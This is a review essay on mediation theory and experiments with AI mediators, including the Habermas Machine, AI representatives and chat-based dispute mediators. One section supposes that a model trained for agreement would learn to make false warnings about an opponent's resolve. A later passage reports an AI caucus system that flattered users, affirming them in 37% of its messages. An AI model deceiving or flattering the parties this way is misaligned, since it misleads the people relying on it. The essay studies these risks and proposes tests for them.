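Kydd's mediators have information of their own. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) studied mediators who must get their information from the parties. In their example, one state makes a final offer to a rival for whom war would cost either 10% or 50% of the prize, with equal probability. Both kinds of rival would accept a generous enough offer. A stingier offer would let the proposer keep another 40% of the prize, but the low-cost rival would reject it and fight. The proposer does better on average with the stingier offer, so it makes that offer, and there is a 50% chance of war.

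A mediator cannot help just by asking the rival what war would cost it. A high-cost rival gains 40% of the prize by telling the mediator that its cost is low, if the proposer will believe the mediator's report. The rival can safely tell the truth if the proposer will not believe the report, but then the report makes no difference.

Fey and Ramsay proved that states can reach exactly the same outcomes by talking directly as they can through a mediator, whatever the mediator's bias and however many public or private messages are sent. The result holds only if the mediator has no information of its own and no power to reward or punish, and each state remains free to reject the settlement and fight. It covers secrets about a state's own costs and resolve, but not the hidden military strength in the model by Hörner and colleagues.

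Their theorem leaves two ways for a messenger to be useful. A messenger can bring independent evidence. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games that indicated neither country would gain from fighting. A messenger can also make talks possible where the parties cannot meet directly, as Norway did by giving Israel political cover for secret talks with the Palestinians.

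### What the records of real conflicts show

Fey and Ramsay checked their theory against 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984, a dataset in which William Dixon had found that mediation promotes settlement. Third parties who arbitrated or got negotiations started roughly doubled the odds that a dispute would end. Go-betweens who acted before any third party had done fact-finding raised the odds by about half, but that estimate is so imprecise that their true effect could be zero or larger than the first group's. The result is compatible with the theorem but supports it only weakly.

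In a laboratory study, 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had a mediator who could only pass messages and act as a sounding board. These pairs reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator, but their average payoffs were no better and may have been lower, so judging a mediator by the number of agreements could be misleading.

Burcu Savun's 2008 study, whose estimates Fey and Ramsay report, provides stronger evidence that information matters. Savun measured how much a mediator was likely to know by its diplomatic missions in the disputants' territories, its trade with them and its alliances. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no such access, 6% with low access, 18% with medium access and 40% with high access. But an ally or major trading partner also has influence over the parties, so these figures may partly reflect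 pressure. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*. They found that manipulation, in which the mediator uses its own leverage on the parties, had the strongest effect on reaching a formal agreement.

In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) summarises his own studies of civil wars, which classify mediators by the side they had supported in the past. In conflicts from 1989 to 2003, mediators who leaned towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements, while those who leaned towards the rebels had no such effect. Svensson argues that a government fears the rebels will misuse the recognition and power a deal gives them, and is less afraid when a friend oversees the talks. Settlements brokered by biased mediators were also more likely to include power-sharing and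 outside security guarantees. Mediators who favoured the government tended to secure it an amnesty, which may make peace easier but lets human-rights abusers go free.

Almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved several mediators. Menninga (2024) found in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* that agreement was more likely when the mediators included a friend of each side, though only in small teams.

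None of these scholars could assign mediators at random. Disputants tend to call in a mediator after failing to settle by themselves, so mediated conflicts are harder than average, and simply comparing them with unmediated ones makes mediation look less effective than it is. Selection can also make mediators look more effective than they are. Svensson found that insiders, such as local religious leaders, raise the chance of a settlement but tend to take the easiest cases. Savun used a statistical model that jointly estimates which conflicts get a mediator and which mediations succeed, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why mediators step in.

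Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become mediators. The argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, and Beber offers qualitative evidence that they are. *Biased Mediation*, another theoretical paper, concludes that the parties accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too great, and that the biased mediators they accept do as well as unbiased ones. If so, data on mediators the parties chose cannot show how a more biased one would have performed.

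The record therefore contradicts the idea that a mediator must be neutral to be useful, but it does not confirm Kydd's explanation. Svensson lists several other ways a biased mediator may help, such as getting the side it favors to make concessions.

### A language model rewarded for agreement

These studies concern human mediators and the states and organisations behind them, so their findings would need to be tested separately on AI. Suppose a developer trains a language model by rewarding it whenever both parties accept a deal, or whenever people on both sides endorse its text. The model then resembles the mediator who only wants peace. If warning that the other side is about to walk out tends to produce concessions, and concessions produce deals, training will make such warnings more common whether or not they are true, even if the model has no intent to deceive. In the border dispute,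 the model might tell State A that B will reject anything longer than nine months, although B had privately accepted twelve. Joint vetting would show both states how the developer trained the model, which would give them good reason to discount the warning.

The comparison could fail if training doesn't produce this habit, or if negotiators believe a fluent machine regardless of its incentives. It could also fail because a program could be the kind of rule-following mediator behind the revelation principle, which Kydd dismissed as an automaton unlike any real diplomat.

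An experiment could compare two versions of one model, one rewarded only for agreements and the other also penalised for false statements. Researchers would give both the same evidence about the parties and count how often each exaggerated a party's resolve. They would also tell the negotiators how each version was trained and check whether its warnings about the other side's resolve still changed their offers.

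Judging by Kydd's second model, a better reward would score a deal that one side later breaks below no deal. To apply it, the developer would need to track agreements for months or years, which is too long for most training methods.

A record of accuracy could also make the model's statements more credible, but warnings are hard to score. If State A concedes after a warning, nobody learns whether State B would have walked out. In Kydd's repeated game, a mediator can protect its record by calling everyone untrustworthy, so the parties would have to count false alarms as well as misplaced trust. They would need to use the same version of the model throughout, and a record from small commercial disputes might be little evidence of its accuracy in a war. The model loses nothing if the parties stop using it, so the incentive to be honest would have to come through its developer or operator.

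A mediator's motives matter less when a party can check the evidence for itself. An AI system could show State A the satellite images behind an estimate of State B's forces and let A's own analysts examine them. Political limits are harder to document.

The parties could also require the model never to distort the truth, and test it beforehand on cases where they know the answer. They would then have to accept that honest reports can make war more likely. In Kydd's example, honestly reporting that a challenger is probably not resolute raises the risk of war from 3% to 20%. The model's honesty also wouldn't stop the parties from lying to it. By Fey and Ramsay's argument, the more reliably the model passes on what a state says about its own resolve, the more that state gains by lying.

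A more promising arrangement might use AI systems that each openly favor one side. Kydd acknowledges that his first mediator looks much like an adviser. An AI delegate working only for State A could credibly tell A that it needs to concede, but such a delegate usually lacks good information about B. A shared mediator could give both delegates the same checkable evidence and leave each to advise its own side.

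## Experiments on AI-written statements of common ground

Sometimes a mediator only needs to find words that everyone will sign, with no secret to keep and no warning to give. The parties can judge such a text for themselves, whatever they think of its author. The best-known experiments on AI mediation tested a system that does this job, the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported results from 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including 2,473 whose answers trained the system.

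### How the system writes a statement

Participants communicate privately with the Habermas Machine, as they would with a mediator in caucus, and never with each other. Groups usually have five members and start from a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
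3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system goes through this process several times, so that the members have a few winners to choose from.
5. The members rank those winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
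6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank these too.
7. Each member says whether the first winning statement or the revised one is better.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, now several generations old. The writer has 70 billion weights and the reward model has 1.4 billion. Tessler and colleagues trained the writer on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. For the reward model, they broke each participant's ranking into pairs and fitted a standard formula to them. If two statements score r₁ and r₂ for a certain person, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A statement that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance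 of being preferred.

The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, to predict people's rankings without special training, and it did worse than the small reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so this result is little evidence of how well current models would do without special training.

The system resembles the earlier mediator whose developer rewards it for agreement, since it selects text mainly by how much people are likely to agree with it. It tells each member what the group supposedly thinks, and members cannot check this because they never see one another's opinions. It does not, however, warn anyone about what the other side will do.

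### Counting the votes

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose three people have to choose among three statements about compulsory voting:

- A: The state should fine people who do not vote.
- B: The state should fine nobody but should make voting easier.
- C: The state should leave the voting system alone.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
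|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | B | A |

Ana and Ben prefer B to C, while Ben and Cleo prefer B to A. So B beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose that, of seven people, three rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its narrowest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 5, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 4, so A also ranks above B and wins.

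The designers chose this method partly because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, a real danger when one model writes all the candidates. Its weakness is that a bare majority can get its way entirely. If Ben moves C to first place and B to second, C beats both other statements 2–1 and wins, even though C is Ana's last choice and B is nobody's.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that a system for finding common ground should protect minorities in every case, and they propose a rule from the 1980s called the proportional veto core. A coalition that makes up a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the statements to it. We can add a fourth statement, D, "Voting is important", which all three people rank third, just behind B. Ana is one third of the group and prefers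 three of the four statements to C, which is more than two thirds, so she can block C. Ben and Cleo can block A, and all three together can block D because they all prefer B to it, so only B is left.

The Schulze method and the veto rule work very differently for rival parties. When two governments with one vote each disagree, neither has a majority, so the Schulze method can eliminate only statements that both rank below the same alternative, and it leaves the rest tied. Under the veto rule, each government could strike out its seven least favourite statements from a list of 16. If individuals vote instead, the Schulze method favours the side with more voters.

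The veto rule's outcome still depends on who writes the list. If a model filled the list with versions of State A's position, State B would use up its vetoes on them, so both states would have to vet the model as carefully as the rule. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They also tested several rules on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people, and found that the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell far short of their standard. A language model that wrote a statement directly usually did well, but it did much worse when the researchers had not tuned it to the population.

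### The comparison with human writers

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for their greater length (an average of 126 words, compared with 105).

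A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

The human mediators were ordinary participants who had only a few minutes to write, so the result does not show that the system would beat a professional. The test also left out critiques and revision, and it covered only drafting, not a mediator's other work, such as deciding whom to see first or when to adjourn.

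Three more groups, totaling 1,692 people, went through the full procedure. They preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like a second draft just because they have put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that never received them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't. This is probably the more useful finding for a mediator, because it suggests that objections improved the text and that participants weren't just being polite.

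### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's. A group in which 80% agree with a proposal and 20% disagree scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores zero. Across the three main sets of participants, agreement rose by about eight points on average after the sessions. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

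In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that reading other people's views is not enough to cause the convergence. The participants did not talk to one another, so the experiment does not show that the system works better than conversation. Groups also converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from the caucus procedure, regardless of who writes the text.

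Participants reported no change of view in about 60% of rounds and a shift towards the group in about 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. A good statement may have expressed a view they already held better than they had themselves.

In April and May 2023 the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a group of 200 people that matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The Sortition Foundation, an organisation that selects people for such assemblies by lot, recruited them. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. Endorsement and the rise in agreement were similar to those in the earlier experiments.

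Every group answered the same questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups' views moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride, but views on Brexit did not change.

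Rivals might find this shift worrying, since a mediator that moves everyone in one direction may be favouring a side. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the movement of opinion. Their test would detect a strong bias more easily than a weak one, and it measures only which side of an issue a text takes. Two states would want to repeat the test on their own dispute before relying on it.

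### What happened to minority views

Members disagreed at the outset in 77% of the main rounds, so the researchers could estimate how far the statements reflected each camp. They used another language model to turn every opinion and statement into a list of numbers, then placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, apparently because the minority objected to the first statements and the system revised them in response.

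Participants moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

A weight of 0.36 is also an average, as Chooi and colleagues point out, so it doesn't guarantee that weight to the minority in any particular dispute. The measure records a text's general position and could miss the one condition that a party cares about. For example, a statement on the border dispute could be halfway between two states' positions and still leave out inspections.

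Newer models do not necessarily treat minority views as fairly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. The models wrote summaries without a simulated election or critiques, and they systematically under-represented minority views. People and language models both rated some of the summaries, but their ratings agreed only weakly, with correlations below 0.4. Parties therefore could not safely rely on another off-the-shelf model to check whether a summary was fair.

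### Strangers with little at stake

The participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were mostly strangers whom the researchers recruited through a crowdsourcing website and paid. No policy depended on their statements, and nobody had to defend a concession to voters or soldiers, or fear what the other side might do with an agreement. The researchers also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, which probably excluded some of the subjects on which a mediator would be most useful.

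The participants also disagreed as individuals, not as members of organised opposing groups, and they could change sides without losing anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises deliberative approaches more broadly for tending to assume there are no organised factions competing for power. A faction can instruct its members to exaggerate their opinions, or to reject every statement until it gets what it wants. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have since tried a related method, but people who volunteer for peacebuilding are unusually willing to look for agreement.

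The experiments did not test joint vetting. DeepMind designed, trained and ran the system. Participants knew an algorithm wrote the statements, but they had no say in which model it used and could not examine it. DeepMind has published the questions and human feedback used to train the system, so a cautious party could check part of the process.

This affects how much the favourable ratings mean. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. Participants might mistake the designers' contestable decisions for a neutral calculation. Rivals who inspected those decisions could trust the system less than the participants did.

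In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say they do not know whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes, or whether trust in the system would survive political conflict. They also note that the system assumes people state their opinions sincerely. They suggest that states might one day use a similar system to negotiate the text of international rules, but they call this speculative and would leave the higher-stakes details to existing methods.

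### Does endorsing a statement count as deliberating?

Several philosophers and political theorists think the experiments measured the wrong thing. In deliberative democracy, the tradition Habermas helped to found, people justify their positions to one another and may change them in response to reasons. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help with this but doubts that a generator of consensus does. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. People must be open to agreement to argue honestly, but they may still end up disagreeing. Habermas himself objected to the project in April 2025, saying that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion (*Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas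 Machine”*, 2025).

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, adds in *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, that the participants worked in isolation and that the researchers never measured whether they came to trust or respect one another. Two people might endorse the same statement and still dislike each other as much as before.

Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that caucus mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, and that conflict resolution may need both. But they argue that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying about how others will react. In their surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and often said they had learned about other views. They also describe "common ground" more modestly than the critics do, as something people accept for the purposes of a discussion but don't necessarily believe.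 A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and negotiators could start from there.

This reply works better for a negotiation than for a democracy, because two hostile states may not need to understand each other deeply to agree on a timetable. But each will need some confidence that the other intends to keep to it, and the experiments offer no evidence that a shared text provides that confidence.

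Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system's design reflects political values that its builders treat as neutral. The builders judge deliberation by whether it is efficient, fair and scalable. They had a language model generate questions from their own examples, then removed any questions they considered offensive. Participants never argue with one another, and the procedure always ends in a statement, so it cannot conclude that the two sides are irreconcilable.

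Some of these criticisms apply only to the experiments. Palomo Hernández grants that a group could bring its own questions. Another criticism is that the system is utilitarian because it adds up predicted satisfaction across the group. This fits a 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine, which uses only the order in which each person ranks the statements. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that designers could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more weight. They also suggest showing people the rankings the reward model predicts for them, so they can correct mistakes. The model may well make more mistakes about people who write in a second language or a non-standard dialect.

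The criticism that the Habermas Machine cannot finish without choosing a statement is harder to dismiss. Its election among 16 statements always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all 16. In Hörner and colleagues' model, by contrast, a mediator prevents wars partly by sometimes walking away. Rival parties would have to add "no agreement" as an option and decide when the system should choose it.

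Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace and challenge individual clauses in a statement. To test whether a clause came from one person's contribution, the system would regenerate the statement without that contribution and check whether the clause disappeared. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a live dispute. Tracing also conflicts with confidentiality when there are only two parties, since each could use it to find out what the other had told the mediator.

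### Vague statements and unchecked facts

A system that seeks endorsement may get it most easily by writing statements with very little content. Both states in the border dispute could endorse "a withdrawal within a reasonable time, with adequate inspections" without getting any closer to a deal. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI characters, uses a scoring guide that separates a statement's quality from its popularity. The guide's example is "the wage should be fair", which may win wide support but score poorly.

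The evidence from 2024 is somewhat reassuring, because outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than human-written ones. But the groups in that research had no more than five members. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that in larger groups the same method might produce short, bland text. They suggest working in stages. For example, 1,000 residents could form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the system would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time. People could inspect the result at each stage. This plan still needs testing, and the system could drop contentious points at every added stage.

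Another weakness of the Habermas Machine is that it does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, but answer that other democratic procedures have the same problem and that a real assembly would hear from experts first. The 2026 paper suggests giving the system a set of balanced, already vetted documents or letting it search the web. It also warns that correcting people's facts could end up silencing a minority. In a conflict, each side will probably have its own experts and account of who fired first, so the parties would have to negotiate over the documents before the AI could use them.

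### AI representatives that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still requires every participant to read, write and come back for a second round. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for individual people in the same kind of exercise. They count a stand-in as faithful if the procedure reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present, and they found it feasible to train models as faithful stand-ins.

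Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, applied the idea on a public website. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion for the user, ranks the available statements and sometimes proposes one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has done. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

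The agents tended to write similar opinions. Opinions written from the agents' notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means that two texts have practically the same content. The average was 0.649 when the agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who did those interviews may have had more unusual views to begin with. Still, agreement among such agents could look like a consensus of their users when it partly reflects what language models tend to write about a subject.

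Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten discussions, with two other language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, but they had few specifics. They scored 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other on a 1-to-5 scale of how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single request to a language model to "be specific" raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being concrete. However, one judge rated the specific statement much worse than a plain summary at representing the agents, while the other rated it much better. The trade-off is plausible, but this test leaves its size very uncertain.

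Users seldom checked what their agents had said. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site, only eight had ever revised one. A government would presumably watch its representative more closely, at least in a single negotiation. Even so, the site's design would make mistakes hard to undo, because correcting an agent's notes affects only what the agent writes afterward. The user has to find and change each earlier opinion by hand.

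## Experiments with AI mediators in two-party disputes

People could endorse a Habermas Machine statement without giving up anything they owned. In a dispute over money or blame, one side's gain can be the other's loss, and a mediator has to help the two sides trade concessions. The parties also tend to be angrier than in ordinary deal-making, because one believes the other has already wronged it. Researchers have begun to test AI mediators in such disputes, mostly with volunteers who act out small consumer or household quarrels, and often with other AI systems playing some or all of the parties.

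### Trading a refund for a review

Like the border dispute, a quarrel over a purchase can have integrative potential if the two sides care about different things. Suppose a buyer wants a refund and the seller wants the buyer's bad review taken down. Each divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much they matter. The buyer gives 80 to getting the refund and 20 to keeping the review up, while the seller gives 20 to keeping the money and 80 to removing the review.

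| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, review removed | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Refund, review stays | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, review removed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No refund, review stays | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Swapping the refund for the review, as a mediator might suggest, would give each side 80 points. If the seller had also put 80 points on the money, every row would total 100, and neither side could gain except at the other's expense.

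Integrative potential measures this difference. If b is the list of the buyer's points and s the list of the seller's, then integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|). Here b · s multiplies the two sides' points issue by issue and adds up the results, and |b| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points. In the example this gives 1 − 3,200/6,800, or about 0.53. The measure is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and 1 when each cares only about issues that do not matter to the other.

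### An AI mediator in a live dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used this measure to test whether an AI mediator helps people find such trades. In their scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to agree on the refund (none, partial or full), what happens to the two reviews, and who apologises.

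The researchers recruited 164 people online in the United States to play the seller. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues, then argued by text chat. Sellers earned $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more if they got what they had said they wanted. They received no bonus if either side walked away. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played every buyer, so each dispute had only one human party.

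Fifty-nine sellers had no mediator, 55 had an AI mediator and 50 had a human one. The human mediators were also recruited online. They had a short list of reasons to step in and a bonus that depended on how much of the possible joint gain the parties realised. In the AI version, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties. Both kinds of mediator could see how the buyer and the seller had allocated their points.

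The AI mediator did not clearly reduce walkouts. Talks ended in a walkout in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Because the groups were small, the true effect of the AI compared with no mediator could be anything from about 25 percentage points fewer walkouts to 11 points more.

Hale and Gratch then asked whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew as integrative potential rose. It did for the seller's points (β = 0.39, p = .04). Here β is the effect's size in standardised units, and the p-value means that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 4% of the time. For the two sides' combined points, the effect was similar but not quite significant at the usual 5% threshold (β = 0.37, p = .056). For the buyer's points, it was smaller and not significant (β = 0.27,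 p = .16). The evidence that the AI made the whole deal more valuable is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helped the human sellers gain more.

Even the result for sellers is fragile. The researchers tested three related scores, and only one passed the threshold. They counted a walkout as zero points for both sides, so a higher score could come from more agreements as well as from better ones. The analysis also left out the disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the AI created more value than the parties would have created alone. Most sellers may also have had little to trade. By the formula above, a seller with average priorities would have had an integrative potential of only about 0.08 with this buyer, because both cared most about the refund.

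The mediators differed much more in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message it offered the parties a choice between returning the jersey for a full refund and keeping it for a partial refund, with both reviews updated. A typical human mediator just told both sides that they would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch think these suggestions may explain the sellers' gains but did not test this. They could do so by forbidding the AI to propose terms in some disputes and comparing the results.

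### Calming people down

The same experiment offers some evidence that an AI mediator can calm an argument. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI intervened, but it did not fall significantly after a human mediator did.

People often calm down after an outburst anyway, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini read the disputes that had no mediator and mark where it would have stepped in. Sellers' negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either, so the AI's messages probably had some effect. Positive emotion also rose after the AI's messages, from 0.09 to 0.14, but the three groups did not differ clearly on this.

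The emotion scores are rough. When Hale and Gratch had people rate 50 of the messages, their ratings agreed moderately with the model's on anger (a correlation of .58) and compassion (.44), but hardly at all on sadness (.10) or fear (.03), both of which are added to anger to make the negative score. For anger alone, the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = .07). The measure also covers only the messages right after each intervention, so it cannot show whether anyone was still calmer when the dispute ended.

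The experiment also made the mediator's work easier in two ways that matter for rival parties. It gave the mediator both sides' priorities, which real disputants might hide or misstate, so it did not test whether people will tell a machine the truth. And the researchers told sellers only afterwards which of the others in the chat had been AI systems, so the sellers' reactions reflected what the mediator wrote, not their views on taking advice from a machine.

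### Novices who mediated like an AI

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reports two earlier studies that used the same jersey dispute without putting an AI between the parties. In the first, GPT-4 was given the transcripts of 1,782 disputes between two people. After each exchange, it rated how badly the parties needed a mediator, without seeing how the dispute ended. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for disputes that later failed and 3.2 for those that succeeded. In the second study, 106 people compared one intervention by GPT-4 with one by a novice human, without being told which was which. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's and 35 the human's. These judges were bystanders, and someone losing the argument might be irritated by a message that a bystander likes.

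The second study put 294 people into 98 live disputes, each between a buyer and a seller with a novice human mediator. The mediators seem to have made little difference, since 81% of disputes ended in agreement when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent. Hale and colleagues then had GPT-4o read each dispute and mark where it would have intervened. For the half of the mediators whose timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% of disputes failed, compared with 29% for the other half. The parties also felt better about the outcome, the fairness of the process and their relationship when the timing was closer.

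This does not show that GPT-4o would have done better than the novices. In a calm dispute, neither the novice nor the model would see any need to speak, so they would count as closely matched, and calm disputes tend to end well regardless of the mediator. A second measure avoids this problem because it includes only disputes in which the novice spoke, and is based on how closely the novice's reasons matched the model's. Closer agreement on reasons was also associated with fewer failures (p = .013), but it might only reflect more attentive novices or disputes where the right response was obvious.

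### Private preparation before the parties meet

Some mediators hold a caucus with each party before the joint meeting, to get that party thinking about the other side, but many skip this step to save time or money. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system to hold these caucuses. Its four modules all run on GPT-4o. One talks to the party, another infers the party's priorities and mood, a third checks each reply before the party sees it, and the last writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint meeting. The system could prepare every party to a dispute at the same time.

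In the experiments, the AI system prepared only one side of the dispute. Thirty-eight students each imagined a quarrel with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests, then spent eight to ten minutes with either the AI system or a professional mediator. The roommates were fictional, and no negotiation followed. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with a human. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 points compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

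The AI also flattered the students, affirming what they had said in about 37% of its messages, almost twice the human rate of 19%. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI had made people more entrenched. With so few students, this is only weak evidence, but it is worrying for a system meant to meet each side privately. If the system told each state in the border dispute that its demands were reasonable, both could start negotiations less willing to compromise.

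Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the system would challenge vague answers and ask what might go wrong. In a second test with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%. Trust in the mediator still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. The sample is too small to say whether the students trusted a less agreeable mediator less. If they did, parties who choose a mediator after a short trial might pick the one that flatters them.

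A larger experiment found that people may not need a conversation to prepare. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports a 267-person test of Trucey, an AI coach that uses negotiation theory to prepare one side. Other participants used a general-purpose AI or read a handbook based on the same theory. Trucey reduced fear slightly more than the general-purpose AI, but handbook readers felt more empowered than users of either AI and found the handbook easier to use. In interviews, participants said they wanted an overview before detailed guidance, but the coach's turn-by-turn chat gave them the details first. The result is more convincing because the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance and had not expected it.

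A mediator's appearance can matter as well as its advice. In *Who is Best at Mediating a Social Conflict?* (2021), pairs of volunteers negotiated the break-up of a company and received the same kind of scripted advice from a person, a computer screen or a small humanoid robot that a person controlled from another room. Pairs with the robot reached more agreements and were more satisfied than those with a visible human mediator. The researchers suggest that the robot's novelty encouraged creative thinking. If so, some of the enthusiasm for a new AI mediator could fade as people get used to it. In contrast, USC Viterbi, an engineering school in Los Angeles, described an experiment in 2019 in which team members paid less attention to a virtual agent called Chris once a conflict began.

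### Simulations with AI on every side

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so several groups have AI models play the disputants as well as the mediator. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, each with several parties and issues. It compared no mediator, a mediator with basic instructions, and a "social" mediator that looks for misunderstandings, anger and faulty reasoning before it speaks. Another model scored how far the parties' positions had converged by the end.

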